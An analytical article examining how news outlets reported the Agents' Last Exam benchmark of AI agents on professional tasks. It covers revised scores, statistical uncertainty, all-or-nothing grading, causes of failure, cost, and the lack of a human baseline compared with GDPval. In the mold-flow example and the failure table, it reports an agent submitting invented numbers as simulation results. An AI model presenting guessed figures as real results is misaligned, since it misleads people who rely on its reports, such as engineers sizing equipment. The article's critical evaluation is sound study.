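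Even when a release was restrained, between 10% and 18% of news stories exaggerated (last column of the table). PYMNTS's change from "outperform" to "replace" and The College Fix's use of "far from human level" for the whole exam resemble those cases. More careful posts might not have prevented either.

Caveats would probably not have reduced the coverage much. Sumner and colleagues found little evidence that exaggerated press releases attracted more coverage than restrained ones. If the same is true of AI research, the researchers could have opened their announcements with Snorkel AI's warning about labor-market forecasts and still received newspaper coverage.

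## Which numbers reached the headlines

The two July articles gave four different percentages for one exam. PYMNTS reported that the best agent passed 26.2% of the tasks, while The College Fix put the top score at 24%. Both gave an average of 2.6% for the hardest tier, and The College Fix added that every leading agent had scored 0% on it. All four figures came from the researchers, and the 26.2% and 24% figures cover the whole public set. The researchers revised their results within about two weeks of submitting the paper, and the articles drew on both the original and the revised results.

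### The revision in June

Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) submitted the first version of the paper on 5 June, and the scores in the PYMNTS article match that version. The October version has lower scores for the same configuration, Codex with GPT-5.5:

| Codex with GPT-5.5 | First version (5 June), as in PYMNTS | October version |
|---|---|---|
| Easiest tier | 42.4% (25 of 59 tasks) | 38.1% (25.5 of 67) |
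| Hardest tier | 8.6% (3 of 35) | 0.0% (0 of 38) |
| All public tasks | 26.2% (39 of 149) | 24.0% (36.5 of 152) |

The researchers published the percentages and the tier sizes, which together give the number of tasks passed. Some of these counts include half a task, presumably from averaging repeated runs. The remaining tasks come from the middle tier, Full-Spectrum. In the October version, the three tiers add up to 160 tasks, not 152, because some tasks count in more than one tier.

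The lower scores appear here in the October version, but they date from June. The Daily Californian had reported the 24% by 19 June, and the paper's reference list gives 11 June as the day the researchers consulted Anthropic's announcement of Claude Fable 5, a model in the revised table. The revised results had therefore been public for at least a month when the two articles appeared. One draft of the paper's appendix has another figure, 25.3%, for GPT-5.5's best result in any harness, so the researchers probably recalculated more than once.

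Almost all of the fall from 26.2% to 24.0% came from the hardest tier. That tier gained three tasks, and Codex with GPT-5.5 went from three passes there to none. On the other tiers combined, the agent passed 36 of 114 tasks in the first version and about 36.5 of 114 in the later one, which is 32% both times. Its pass rate on the easiest tier fell by about four points because the tier grew from 59 tasks to 67 while the agent passed about as many as before.

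The revision changed the results on a few very hard tasks, which was enough to move the overall figure from above 25% to below it. It did not show that agents were worse at most of the work than the researchers had first thought. The College Fix's headline, "below 25%", would have been false under the first version. It was true under the revised results, which fell a task and a half short of 38, a quarter of the 152 tasks.

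The College Fix's headline was also slightly out of date, because Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol had by then passed 30.6% of the same 152 tasks, according to Berkeley RDI. The figure was correct for the models in the study, but the headline referred to "AI models" in general.

### Three tasks out of 35

The hardest tier is so small that a single task moves an agent's score by almost three points. On one run through 35 tasks, an agent can score 0%, 2.9%, 5.7% or 8.6%, but nothing in between, so Codex's 8.6% must have been three passes. (The text of the first version puts the tier at 36 tasks, but three passes out of 36 would be 8.3%, so the 35 in its results table is evidently the number the researchers used.)

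Both articles reported an average of 2.6%, taken over many configurations in the first version. By coincidence, the October table also shows 2.6% beside individual configurations, where it means that each passed one of the 38 tasks.

With so few tasks, chance can change an agent's score considerably. If the tasks were a random sample from a large pool of equally hard work, an agent that passed three of 35 could have a true pass rate from about 2% to 23%, at the usual 95% confidence level. An agent that passed none of 38 could have a true rate as high as about 9%. These ranges overlap, so for one agent 8.6% and 0% are not clearly different. If three passes were spread at random among the 73 attempts in the two versions, all three would fall in the version with 35 about one time in ten.

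The overall figure is more precise but still uncertain. On the same assumption, 39 passes out of 149 are compatible with a true rate between roughly 20% and 34%. PYMNTS's 26.2% and The College Fix's 24% both fall well within that range, so neither the decimal point nor the cut-off deserves much weight. These calculations are only a guide, since the researchers did not pick the tasks at random and chose the hardest ones because agents fail them.

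Chance is still a poor explanation for the revision itself, because other agents lost passes too. The first version lists 12 pairings of a model with a mainstream harness, which averaged about 3.4% on the hardest tier, or around 14 passes in 420 attempts. The October version lists 16 such pairings, with four passes in 608 attempts. Codex's drop to zero is further evidence against chance, because its score would have stayed above zero if the researchers had run it again and averaged the new results with the old one.

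Sun and colleagues do not seem to have published a reason for the change. They may have corrected the grading of some tasks or substituted harder tasks for ones that agents could pass. Moving the three passed tasks to an easier tier would not by itself explain the change, because Codex's passes outside the hardest tier would then have risen by about three, but they rose by only half a task.

If the researchers corrected a grading error, PYMNTS printed a wrong score, but if they replaced the tasks, both scores could be right because they would be for different exams.

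PYMNTS's example of a costly run has the same weakness. The agent was Opus 4.7 in ALE-Claw, a simple harness that the researchers wrote, and its 2.9% score meant it passed one task out of 35. In the October table, the same model and harness cost $594 on the hardest tier and passed no tasks.

PYMNTS described the run's $630 cost as "enormous computing resources". That is $18 for each of the 35 tasks, which typically took professionals days or weeks. An employer would gladly pay that for a correct result. But 34 of the 35 results did not earn full credit, which matters far more than the cost.

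PYMNTS concluded from the run that spending more does not reliably make agents better, a claim that has stronger support elsewhere in the paper. In the October version, ALE-Claw passed 23.0% of tasks with GPT-5.5, at a cost of $326 for the whole public set, and 18.4% with Opus 4.7, at a cost of $1,164. But many readers would probably take the claim to mean that giving the same agent a larger budget may not help, and a comparison of two models with different prices and behavior does not test that.

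### An average of 2.6% and a score of 0%

The two figures that The College Fix gave for the hardest tier seem to conflict, because if every agent scores 0%, the average is also 0%. The conflict remains even if the 0% applied only to the leading agents, because in the first version of the paper the best agent overall, Codex with GPT-5.5, was among those that passed some of the tier's tasks.

The simpler explanation is that the article combined two sets of results. The 2.6% is in the abstract of the first version, and the 0% is in Dawn Song's thread of 11 June, which followed the revision. The 24% also belongs to the revised results. The College Fix therefore put a current overall score next to an outdated average without indicating that they came from different editions of the exam.

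The 0% figure is too sweeping even for the revised results. In the October table, four configurations each passed one of the 38 hardest tasks: GPT-5.5 in ALE-Claw, in Cursor and in Droid, and Opus 4.7 in Cursor. The other 12 mainstream configurations passed none, so the average across all 16 is about 0.7%, or four passes in 608 attempts. The table also lists many models run in the OpenClaw harness. They all scored zero on this tier, and including them would bring the average below 0.4%.

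Song may have been referring to fewer agents. The College Fix names Fable 5, GPT-5.5 and Composer 2.5, and all three scored 0% in their own developers' harnesses (Claude Code, Codex and Cursor). The sentence is accurate if it refers only to those results. But GPT-5.5 passed one of the hardest tasks in three other harnesses, so the article's readers could not safely conclude that the model could not do any of them.

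Sun and colleagues had already given a better figure in a talk that Snorkel AI published on 30 June. They said mainstream configurations had an average full pass rate below 1% on the hardest tier, which agrees with the October table. The College Fix printed the old average on 20 July, and PYMNTS printed it on 24 July.

The 2.6% and "below 1%" averages cover different groups of agents, which makes the drop look smaller than it was. PYMNTS correctly described the 2.6% as an average "across all the systems tested"; it is the mean of all 25 distinct configurations in the first version's table. The "below 1%" figure covers only the mainstream configurations, whose average fell from about 3.4% to about 0.7%.

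The agents fail nearly every time on the hardest tier in either set of results. But the mix-up made The College Fix's account of that tier contradict itself, and a writer who had compared the two figures would have had a reason to ask Sun about them.

### "All the assignments"

PYMNTS reported that researchers had gathered 1,490 work assignments and that the best system completed 26.2% "of all the assignments". Together, these figures imply that the system, Codex, completed about 390 assignments, but it completed 39 out of 149.

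Sun and colleagues divide the 1,490 task instances into 150 public ones, 1,017 private ones and 323 that still awaited quality control, so no agent could have taken the whole collection. (The paper's counts of the public set range from 149 to 152.) Outside experts submitted 960 of the instances, and the researchers commissioned the other 530.

Cost is one reason for testing agents on a small part of the collection. Sun and colleagues estimate that running a leading agent on one task costs $3 to $10 on average and takes tens of minutes to several hours. At those prices, 1,490 tasks would cost roughly $4,500 to $15,000 per configuration, and the researchers tested dozens of configurations.

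A sample of 150 tasks is enough for a rough estimate if they resemble the rest. To check this, Sun and colleagues ran one configuration, Claude Code with Opus 4.7, on the full pool. They sorted the tasks into clusters of related fields and compared the pass rate in each cluster with the rate on the public tasks. The correlation was 0.89, where 1 would be a perfect match, and they conclude that the public set is representative.

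The correlation shows that the fields where this agent struggled on the public tasks were mostly those where it struggled on the full pool, but it does not show that the two sets are equally hard. In most clusters the agent passed a larger share of the full pool, because the public set is weighted towards the hardest tasks.

The hardest tier makes up 38 of the 152 public tasks, or a quarter. Those 38 tasks are about 3% of the 1,167 public and private instances that had cleared quality control. The hardest work therefore has about eight times as much weight in the headline scores as in the collection that PYMNTS described.

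Codex with GPT-5.5 passed 32% of the public tasks outside the hardest tier. If it did equally well on the private ones, it would pass about 31% of the full pool, or more if the private tasks are easier. This rough estimate is untested because only Claude Code with Opus 4.7 took the full pool. It suggests that a headline about "all the assignments" might have read "fail 7 out of 10", which is only slightly better for the agents.

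There is also a reasonable case for giving hard tasks more weight. A pool of volunteered projects does not mirror the economy either, since it depends on which experts took part and which projects they had saved. Because the researchers chose the mix of tasks in both cases, neither the public score nor a score on the full pool measures the share of professional work that agents can do.

The mix of tasks also changes by design. Sun and colleagues plan to replace public tasks with private ones, and they said in the June talk that they would do so every six months. They list 147 public tasks on an archived leaderboard and 122 in version 1.1, which they released later. Replacing tasks makes it harder for companies to train on the test, but a journalist who compares this year's pass rate with next year's will be comparing scores on partly different tasks unless the researchers rerun the old models.

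### How well "3 out of 4" holds up

Most of these corrections don't affect PYMNTS's headline. The best configuration failed 73.8% of the public tasks in the first version and 76.0% in the October version, and "3 out of 4" is a fair rounding of both. The round fraction was also a better choice than the exact percentage, which the revision had already made out of date. The College Fix's "below 25%" was more precise than the data could support.

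The headline somewhat overstated how well "AI agents" performed as a group, because it used the best agent's result. The 16 mainstream configurations in the October table passed about 16% of the tasks on average. The weakest, Grok 4.3 in its own harness, passed 6.6%.

For PYMNTS's readers, though, the best agent's result is the right one to report, because a company choosing software can ignore the products that came last. In the June talk, the researchers stressed that no single agent was best at everything, so a company that used the strongest agent for each kind of task might do better than any single agent in the table.

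Which agent did best depends on the measure. Codex with GPT-5.5 had the highest full pass rate, but GPT-5.5 in ALE-Claw had the highest mean score (45.8 out of 100), which includes partial credit.

The results by field would have been more useful to a business than any overall figure. Sun and colleagues averaged the mean scores of GPT-5.5 and Fable 5 over several harnesses. Both models did best in computational mathematics and in agriculture and the environment, scoring roughly 55 to 85, and worst in education, scoring below 25. They scored about 50 to 55 in business and legal work, the part of the exam closest to the work of the finance chiefs PYMNTS writes for.

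## What the exam counts as failure

The averages by field include partial credit, so an agent could average 50 in legal work while failing most of its legal tasks. The headline figures exclude partial credit, as PYMNTS reported. The leading agents' mean scores, which Sun and colleagues also publish, are nearly twice as high as their headline figures.

### How an agent earns a score

Before each run, a program copies the input files to the virtual machine and opens the software the task requires. The agent then works until it stops on its own or five hours pass. The scoring program checks whatever is in the output folder, usually against the hidden reference files, and returns a number from 0 to 1, where only a 1 counts as a full pass.

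The five-hour limit matters little in practice, even though the projects took professionals days or weeks. Only 3.8% of runs reached it (6.4% on the hardest tier), and the scoring program still scored the files those runs had saved. Codex reached the limit in 2.0% of its runs, so its pass rate would have risen by only about two points even if more time had turned all of them into passes.

The researchers grade the result and not the method. In the June talk, Sun and colleagues mentioned biology tasks in which agents ignored a 3D brain viewer, read the files from the command line and passed anyway. For numerical answers, the expert sets an acceptable range, and anything inside it earns full credit.

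Most tasks also have a precondition, for example that the required file exists and opens. An agent that fails the precondition scores 0, however good the rest of its work is. In one machining task, the agent has to write the instructions for a computer-controlled cutting tool. The scoring program simulates the cut and gives a 0 if the tool collides with something or gouges the part. Otherwise it samples 10,000 points on the surface of the simulated part and measures how far they lie from the reference shape:

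> score = 0.70 × (share of surface within 0.3 mm) + 0.30 × (share of surface within 2.0 mm)

Suppose 90% of the surface is within 0.3 mm and all of it is within 2.0 mm. The score is 0.70 × 0.90 + 0.30 × 1.00 = 0.93, and the agent fails. By this formula, the agent can pass only if every sampled point is within 0.3 mm.

The precondition is easy to defend, since a real collision could break the tool or ruin the workpiece, however accurate the rest of the shape was. It is harder to say whether a 0.93 should count as a failure, because that depends on what the part is for and whether a second cut could correct it.

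### Two failed projects

Sun and colleagues describe several runs by Claude Code with Opus 4.7 in detail. In one, the agent had to simulate how plastic fills a mold, which helps manufacturers decide how to build the mold and run the process. Its instructions were to open a prepared project in the engineering program Moldex3D, enter the settings, run the simulation, and record the resulting pressures, forces, times, volume and weight in a file. The scoring program accepted numbers within 1% of a hidden reference value.

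The agent navigated Moldex3D and submitted a results file. It scored 0.476 and therefore failed. Some of the numbers in the file were the agent's own estimates rather than results from a completed simulation.

An engineer who knew which numbers the agent had guessed could keep the setup and rerun the simulation, but one who didn't might choose a molding machine with too little clamping force. Benjamin Liu had warned in June about this kind of plausible but wrong answer. The partial credit makes it look better than it is, because a file that mixes measurements with guesses is less than half as useful as a correct one and may be worse than no file.

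In another run, the agent had to turn a recording of a piece for 27 instruments into a printed score and a MIDI file, which stores the notes as data. It also had to supply a screenshot of the music in a notation program. With all three files present, pitch and rhythm would each count for 30% of the grade, dynamics for 20%, and the choice of instruments and the page layout for 10% each. The agent exported only the MIDI file, so it got a 0, and the grading program never compared its notes with the reference.

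That zero is no evidence about whether the agent can transcribe music. The agent may not even have tried, because it had found a project in the notation program that matched the brief and seems to have exported the file from there. A customer who ordered sheet music would still be right to refuse a delivery without any. But the screenshot's main purpose is apparently to prove that the agent did the work in proper notation software. Leaving out only the screenshot would also have meant a 0, although a customer who received good sheet music would hardly have missed it.

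### Pass rate and mean score

The pass rate treats the mold-flow run and the transcription alike, as two failures. The mean score counts them as 47.6 and 0. For Codex with GPT-5.5, the configuration behind both headlines, the two measures compare as follows in the October version of the paper:

| Tier | Full pass rate | Mean score (out of 100) | Average score on the failed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
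| Easiest | 38.1% | 64.7 | 43 |
| Middle | 22.7% | 36.0 | 17 |
| Hardest | 0.0% | 11.2 | 11 |

The last column can be calculated from the other two. On the easiest tier, the agent passed 38.1% of tasks, and because each pass is worth 100 points, these add 38.1 points to the mean. The remaining 26.6 points come from the 61.9% of tasks it failed, an average of about 43 points per failed task.

For the easiest tier, an editor could write "AI agent fails 6 in 10 tasks" or "AI agent scores 65%". The first headline suggests a worker no one would keep employing, and the second suggests a mediocre student. For the middle tier, the options would be "fails more than 3 in 4" and "scores 36%". For the hardest tier, "fails every task" and "scores 11%" both sound bad, but only the first sounds hopeless.

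The distinction also affects The College Fix's headline, which said AI models "score below 25%". Many readers would probably picture an exam marked out of 100 on which the best model got fewer than 25 marks. The closest measure on ALE is the mean score, which was 45.8 for the best configuration. The headline used the share of tasks with full marks. "Pass fewer than 25% of job tasks" would have been just as short and more accurate.

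However, the mean score is more misleading if readers take a score of 65 to mean that an agent did 65% of a job and left 35% for a person. The points come from formulas that make the output checkable, and these need not match the labor involved or the value of the result. A machined part that is 1 mm too large all over would earn 0.30 under the formula above, even if it fitted nothing. In an animation task, Claude Code with Opus 4.7 had to reproduce a performance of about 13.6 seconds. It submitted about 4 seconds of subdued movement and earned 0.43. On some tasks, an agent gets credit for downloading the right file, even if it does nothing useful with it.

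The mean can also be too low, because a project that fails a precondition scores zero even if the rest of the work is good. Some of the projects that scored zero might have taken a person only a minute to finish.

Despite its faults, partial credit helps show whether the strict pass rate hides much nearly finished work. The pass rate probably doesn't hide much on the middle and hardest tiers, where failed tasks earned only 17 and 11 points on average. Failed preconditions lower these averages, but it would take a great many of them to hide work that was mostly good. The easiest tier's average of 43 leaves more room for near misses, but it can't show how many there were, because a few very good files and many poor ones could produce the same average.

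Near misses have probably become more important since July. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, a November leaderboard for a newer set of 122 tasks, lists Google's Gemini 4 Carbon in the ALE-Claw harness with a pass rate of 45.9% and a mean score of 77.4. By the same arithmetic, its failed tasks averaged about 58 points. An editor could now accurately write either that the best agent fails more than half of its tasks or that it scores 77%.

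### The case for and against strict grading

Other benchmarks also use all-or-nothing grading. *APEX-Agents* (2026) describes a test of 480 tasks in which an agent passes a task only if it meets every criterion, because the criteria "are all must-haves". Clients treat many kinds of professional work the same way. A court may refuse a filing that lacks one required document, and a single wrong formula in a financial model can make results wrong throughout.

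*sudo L7* (2026), a test of whether coding agents can work like senior engineers, gives another reason. It can fail an agent for one confident claim that the agent's work doesn't support, even if everything else is good, because people who catch a colleague exaggerating once will trust the whole report less. Likewise, an engineer who discovers that the agent estimated one of the numbers in the mold-flow run has to check all of them, including those that are right.

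Under strict grading, though, the pass rate can be much lower than the share of the work an agent gets right, and the gap grows with the number of things that have to be right. Suppose a task asks for 20 figures, and an agent gets each one right 95% of the time. If the errors are independent, the agent gets all 20 right on only about 36% of attempts (0.95 to the 20th power). Someone who heard only the 36% pass rate would badly underestimate how much of the agent's output was correct.

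The stronger objection is that people rarely have to deliver finished work in one attempt without feedback. A client who receives a MIDI file without the sheet music will usually write back and ask for it. When an expert proposes a flawed task for ALE, the researchers themselves send it back for revision, but an agent that leaves out a file gets no chance to add it.

*UpBench* (2025) describes a benchmark built on jobs from the labor market. An agent completes a job only if it meets all the required criteria, but the researchers also let it retry the jobs it failed, with feedback from a person, and measure how many it then passes. ALE has no such measure, so it cannot show whether a failed task needed only a sentence of feedback or had to be redone from the beginning.

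Someone who wants to let an agent work alone and use the result without reading it needs the strict pass rate, and probably an even stricter standard, since the scoring program checks only what its author thought of. A manager who plans to have an employee review the work needs to know how long it takes to find and fix the mistakes, which neither of ALE's measures shows.

*sudo L7* uses a compromise in which only the criteria its designers marked as crucial or critical decide whether an attempt passes, so an agent can make a minor slip and still succeed. Under a rule like that, the transcription would still have failed without its sheet music, but probably not for lacking a screenshot. Fewer agents would fail, and a failure would more reliably indicate a serious error.

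### Why the agents failed

PYMNTS attributed the low scores to agents losing track over many steps and missing their own mistakes, while Sun told The College Fix that agents lack practice in execution-heavy work and choose or change methods badly.

PYMNTS's main evidence was the drop in the pass rate from the easier tasks to the hardest. But the researchers sorted the tasks into tiers by how well agents do on them, not by length, so the drop doesn't show that length is the cause. The running times in the first version of the paper suggest that length is at most part of the cause. Codex with GPT-5.5 averaged about 31 minutes per task on the easiest tier, 25 on the middle one and 50 on the hardest. Its pass rate on the middle tier was less than half its rate on the easiest, even though it spent less time per task there. Running time is an imperfect measure of a task's length, though, because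 an agent that gives up early has a short run.

Sun and colleagues studied why Claude Code with Opus 4.7 failed. Codex read the logs of each failed run and wrote a report on what the agent had done right and wrong. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, then assigned each report to a category.

| Category | Share of failures | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Approach | 47% | Wrong strategy (30%), work abandoned or incomplete (17%) |
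| Understanding | 31% | Missing knowledge of the field (25%), invented data or results (6%) |
| Execution | 22% | Wrong output format (10%), errors in code or calculation (8%), trouble with graphical software (4%) |

These results best fit Sun's remark about choosing methods, since a wrong strategy is the largest single cause of failure. The table puts execution last, but this doesn't contradict Sun's other remark, about execution-heavy work. Sun seems to have meant carrying out a whole project, while the table's "execution" covers only mistakes in following a sound plan.

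PYMNTS's explanation is harder to match to the classification, which has no category for losing track. Abandoned work comes closest, at 17%, and a more careful agent might have caught some of the bugs and format errors. The classification therefore neither confirms nor rules out this explanation, but it gives no reason to treat task length as the main cause.

The paper is inconsistent on this point. In the main text, the researchers combine the approach and understanding categories, which make up roughly three quarters of the failures, and conclude that the main bottleneck is knowledge of the field. But they instructed GPT-4o to use the approach category only when the agent "understood the domain but chose the wrong plan". By that definition, almost half of the failures were not due to missing knowledge. Missing knowledge alone accounted for 25%, even though the instructions defined it broadly,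 as any mistake an expert in the field would have avoided.

The main text gives one observation in support of its reading. Graphical software is the main tool named in 34% of the public tasks, but most agents seldom use it and write improvised scripts instead. The researchers attribute this to a lack of specialized knowledge. It could equally be a lack of practice, which is closer to what Sun told The College Fix. Developers have trained these models on far more code than engineering software, and an agent may know what Moldex3D is for but not have learned to wait for it to finish.

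What a company should do depends on why agents fail. If they fail because projects are long, PYMNTS's advice to give them narrow tasks should help. If they fail because they choose bad methods, a manager might do better to keep the project whole and specify the method. If they lack knowledge of the field, neither change would help much, and the company would have to supply the knowledge or wait for a better model.

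The percentages are only a rough guide. The researchers don't describe having people check the two models' verdicts, and many failures would fit more than one category. In the mold-flow run, the agent invented results, which belongs under understanding, but it also stopped before the simulation had produced them, which belongs under approach. The classification also leaves out runs that timed out. It covers only one configuration, and a better agent's failures might have a different mix of causes. The first version of the paper reports that this configuration passed 14.1% of the tasks, compared with 26.2% for Codex with GPT-5.5.

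### Whether more spending helps

PYMNTS used a single expensive run to illustrate its point that more spending does not reliably improve results. The cost analysis by Sun and colleagues supports the point better. The editor Cursor, running its own model Composer 2.5, cost $87 for the whole public set and had a mean score of 38.5. Claude Code with Fable 5 cost $2,402, more than any other configuration, and scored 40.5. Longer runs did not reliably score higher either. ALE-Claw with GPT-5.5 had the highest mean score, 45.8, and took about 51 hours in total, while Claude Code with Opus 4.8 took 466 hours and scored 37.2.

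In the June talk, Sun and colleagues said a well-designed lightweight harness can cut costs by 41% with no meaningful loss of performance.

A company therefore can't assume that the most expensive agent is the best, and PYMNTS's word "reliably" is fair. But these comparisons are between products from different developers, whose prices vary for many reasons. Within one family of models, paying more did help. The archived leaderboard of Sun and colleagues includes three newer OpenAI models, all running in Codex. GPT-6 Luna passed 25.0% of the tasks for $21, GPT-6 Sol passed 32.2% for $318, and GPT-6 Astra passed 34.2% for $1,100. Sol cost about 15 times as much as Luna and scored seven percentage points higher, while Astra cost more than three times as much as Sol and scored two points higher.

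None of these comparisons had the same agent put more work into the same task. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) tested something close to that in *AgentTime*. They gave three agents 222 tasks from 18 benchmarks, including 12 tasks from ALE, and asked the agents to keep working for a set time. For each task, the longest requested time was typically 16 times the shortest.

Claude Code with Fable 5.1 worked only 1.9 times longer when asked to work 16 times as long, so its results are a weak test of extra effort. GPT-6 Astra in Codex is a better test because it worked about 12 times longer. Its score stayed the same on 64% of the tasks, rose on 23%, and presumably fell on the remaining 13%. Some of the added time was idle. In 14 of the 158 Astra runs that the researchers could classify, the agent went to sleep after it appeared to have finished.

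The experiment is limited evidence about ALE. Many of its tasks were short questions on which an agent may have had full marks from the start. Each agent also made only one attempt per time setting, so chance accounts for some of the changes in score. More time could matter a great deal when a task was unfinished. On one computer task, Fable 5.1 earned 36% when Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked for 15 minutes of work and 100% when they asked for an hour.

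Doing 12 times the work for a better result on about a quarter of the tasks is worthwhile only if computing is cheap. At ALE's usual $3 to $10 per task, 12 times the work would cost $36 to $120, and an employer might well pay that for a one-in-four chance of a better result.

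## What "human level" was compared with

The College Fix's headline compares AI models with people, but no people took the exam. A human baseline is the score people get on the same tasks, under the same rules and grading. Sun and colleagues report no human baseline in the October version of their paper, and every row of their results table is for an AI agent. Engineers did a dry run of each task before the researchers accepted it. This is probably the closest anyone came to taking the exam, but the paper gives no scores or times for these runs.

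Later releases don't provide a human baseline either. Every entry on Sun and colleagues' archived leaderboard is an AI model in a harness, as are all 15 entries on the newer leaderboard Snorkel AI published in November. Sun and colleagues' public dataset lists the instructions, software and input files for each task, but apparently no human score or completion time.

"Far from human level" is therefore an inference from where the tasks came from. There are good arguments both for and against it.

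### The argument from finished projects

Every task came from work that an expert had already finished, and reviewers had checked that the brief contained enough information to complete it. An agent that fails a task has therefore failed to do something that at least one person has done. On this view, testing people is unnecessary because the finished projects already show what people can do.

The grading also allows a second expert to work somewhat differently from the first. In the June talk, Sun and colleagues pointed out that a cutting tool can follow many valid paths to the same shape, and any of them can pass. For tasks with several distinct correct answers, the researchers keep a pool of acceptable ones.

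Even the 1% tolerance in the mold-flow task is less strict than it sounds. An engineer who entered the specified settings and let the simulation finish would presumably get almost the same numbers as the reference, because both would come from the same program.

The analysis of failed runs offers a little more support, since GPT-4o attributed a quarter of the failures to mistakes an expert would have avoided. But this comparison relies on a language model's estimate of what experts would do.

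### Why a finished project is not a human score

The expert who contributed a project usually supplied the reference answer too, so that expert would score 100% almost by definition. Readers would want to know how a second expert would do, starting from the same brief as the agent.

The second expert would lack the first one's knowledge of the client, the data and the purpose of the work. The first expert also had the advantage of choosing which project to submit, and people are unlikely to submit projects that went badly. For some tasks, the reference comes from a published paper or dataset, so even the contributor might not match it.

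Tasks that call for judgment would probably cause the most trouble. In the chest X-ray task, two of the three tables have to match the hidden reference exactly, but a radiologist could reasonably prefer the other reader's box on an unclear image. A second expert could also give a file the wrong name or format, as agents do.

The time allowed would affect people's scores even more. If people had to redo these days or weeks of work within the agents' five-hour limit, many would run out of time, and they might well score lower than the agents on part of the exam. Without a limit, they would surely do much better. A newspaper could report either result as the "human level".

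The gap in time may be smaller than it looks, because the original projects could have included meetings, data collection and false starts that the exam version leaves out. In a table comparing ALE with other benchmarks, Sun and colleagues describe the tasks as taking "Hours-Weeks".

It is also unclear which human the headline's "human level" refers to. Judging by their names, the hardest tasks include translating a Yi manuscript, laying out a circuit board, checking merger documents for consistency and scoring the difficulty of an aerobic gymnastics routine. Hardly anyone could do two of these. One person attempting the whole public set would probably pass far less than the 24% of tasks that Codex with GPT-5.5 passed, so "human level" has to mean the level of a different specialist for each task. That standard is reasonable for professional work, but much higher than most readers would picture.

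### How OpenAI compared models with professionals

*GDPval*, by Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues at OpenAI, measured AI models directly against people. It covers 44 occupations that consist mostly of computer work, from the nine sectors that contribute most to the US economy. Workers in these occupations together earn about $3 trillion a year. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. Each task has a request, often with reference files, and a deliverable such as a report, spreadsheet or slide deck. An expert needs seven hours on average to complete one.

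For 220 of the tasks, the researchers asked other professionals in the same occupation to judge the results. The judges saw the request, the files and the unlabelled deliverables, and ranked the deliverables by how well they met the request. A model's main score is the share of comparisons in which a judge rated its work better than the human's (a win) or equally good (a tie).

According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can Already Do Some Work Tasks*, the people who wrote the tasks also produced the human deliverables. This gave them much the same advantage as ALE's experts, but their work didn't automatically count as correct, because a judge could prefer the model's version.

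The judging was not perfectly blind, because some models had recognizable styles and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. The judges also agreed with each other in only 71% of cases. This is a concern for ALE too, because it suggests that one expert would not always accept another's answer.

For this kind of comparison, the researchers ran each model three times on every task and had three people judge each result, which makes 1,980 comparisons per model. Each comparison took more than an hour on average, so judging one model took roughly 2,000 hours. Sun and colleagues wanted to avoid that much work, which is one reason ALE uses programs to score results, while GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark built from freelance projects, use human judges.

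A human baseline for ALE would be expensive, but the researchers would have to measure it only once, not for every new model. If a specialist needed two eight-hour days per task, the 152 public tasks would take about 2,400 hours. The College Fix's readers would have learned more from the agents' scores if they had also seen a human baseline for even 20 or 30 tasks.

### From 47.6% to 84.9%

In the first results, from 2025, the best model was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, which won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons. The judges preferred the professional's work in the rest. Patwardhan and colleagues also estimated the effect of having an expert try a model first and do the job personally if the result was unsatisfactory. This could save time and money in the scenarios they analyzed, even though every model lost most of its comparisons.

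Press coverage of GDPval was nearly the opposite of the coverage of ALE. Gizmodo's headline said ChatGPT could already do some work tasks "as Well as Humans". The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) and Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* gave a similar impression. Gizmodo sensibly limited its claim with the word "some", and The College Fix would have benefited from a similar limit.

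The scores rose quickly after that. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5*, from April 2026, gives results for four models that Sun and colleagues also tested on ALE:

| Model | GDPval: wins or ties against professionals | ALE: highest full pass rate in any harness (October version) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | 24.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.0% | 20.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 80.3% | 20.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.3% | 15.8% |

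The model whose result was called "far from human level" had matched or beaten professionals in about 85% of comparisons on another test of professional work. Both tests rank the four models in the same order, although GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.7 are practically tied on ALE. The tests seem to differ mainly in what counts as success.

OpenAI has an interest in a benchmark on which its own products do well, but it published the 2025 results with a competitor's model in first place, which is some reason to trust the design.

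Later comparisons may involve people less. When Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests AI models, ran newer ones on GDPval tasks in September, it compared them with each other. It reported, for instance, that GPT-6 Astra took 24 turns per task and Claude Opus 5 took 60. Patwardhan and colleagues had already written that stronger models could eventually replace the human expert as the standard of comparison.

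### Why the two tests support opposite headlines

GDPval's tasks suit AI models better. Each request contains all the context, and models did worse in a separate experiment when the researchers left some out. GDPval excludes work that depends on proprietary software, unwritten knowledge or communication with other people. ALE also gives the agent a written brief, but the agent may then have to use a specialist program such as Moldex3D.

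A larger difference is that GDPval's judges state a preference, while ALE's scoring programs check the result against a fixed standard. Suppose a model writes a market report in which one figure is 3% off. A judge might still prefer it to a professional's report that is accurate but badly organized. The model would fail on ALE if that figure had a 1% tolerance. The professional might also fail, perhaps for leaving out a required table. We therefore can't conclude from an 84.9% score on GDPval that 85% of the model's work was correct, or from a 24% score on ALE that people would have scored much higher.

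Appearance can also influence preferences. Claude Opus 4.1 did especially well on formatting and slide layout. GPT-5's win rate rose by five percentage points when the researchers told it to check its files more carefully, including how they looked. The Decoder reported that Claude Opus 4.1 won 48% of comparisons on PowerPoint files but only 14% on plain text, where layout matters little. However, the plain-text tasks come from different occupations, so format may not fully explain the gap.

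A preference can be affected by appearance without being superficial. Clients also care whether they can read a report, and GDPval's judges had spent years in the occupation. When they preferred the human's work, it was usually because the model had not fully followed the instructions. ALE is better at catching a wrong number in a tidy file, while GDPval is better at showing whether a professional would choose the AI's work over a colleague's, which is closer to what "human level" ordinarily means.

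### What the phrase can fairly mean

Dawn Song's original sentence, about only the hardest tasks, is easier to defend than the headline. The mainstream agents passed fewer than 1% of their attempts at the hardest tier. If a second group of experts, given as much time as they needed, passed only one task in five, they would still be more than 20 times as successful. It seems very likely that they would do at least that well, since other experts had finished the projects. The argument is weaker for newer agents, since the archived leaderboard of Sun and colleagues shows Claude Opus 5.5 passing 15.8% of the tier.

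Even for the June agents, the comparison applies only to work that the researchers grouped together because agents fail at it. Someone could also collect tasks that agents pass and most specialists fail, and agents would be "far above human level" on those.

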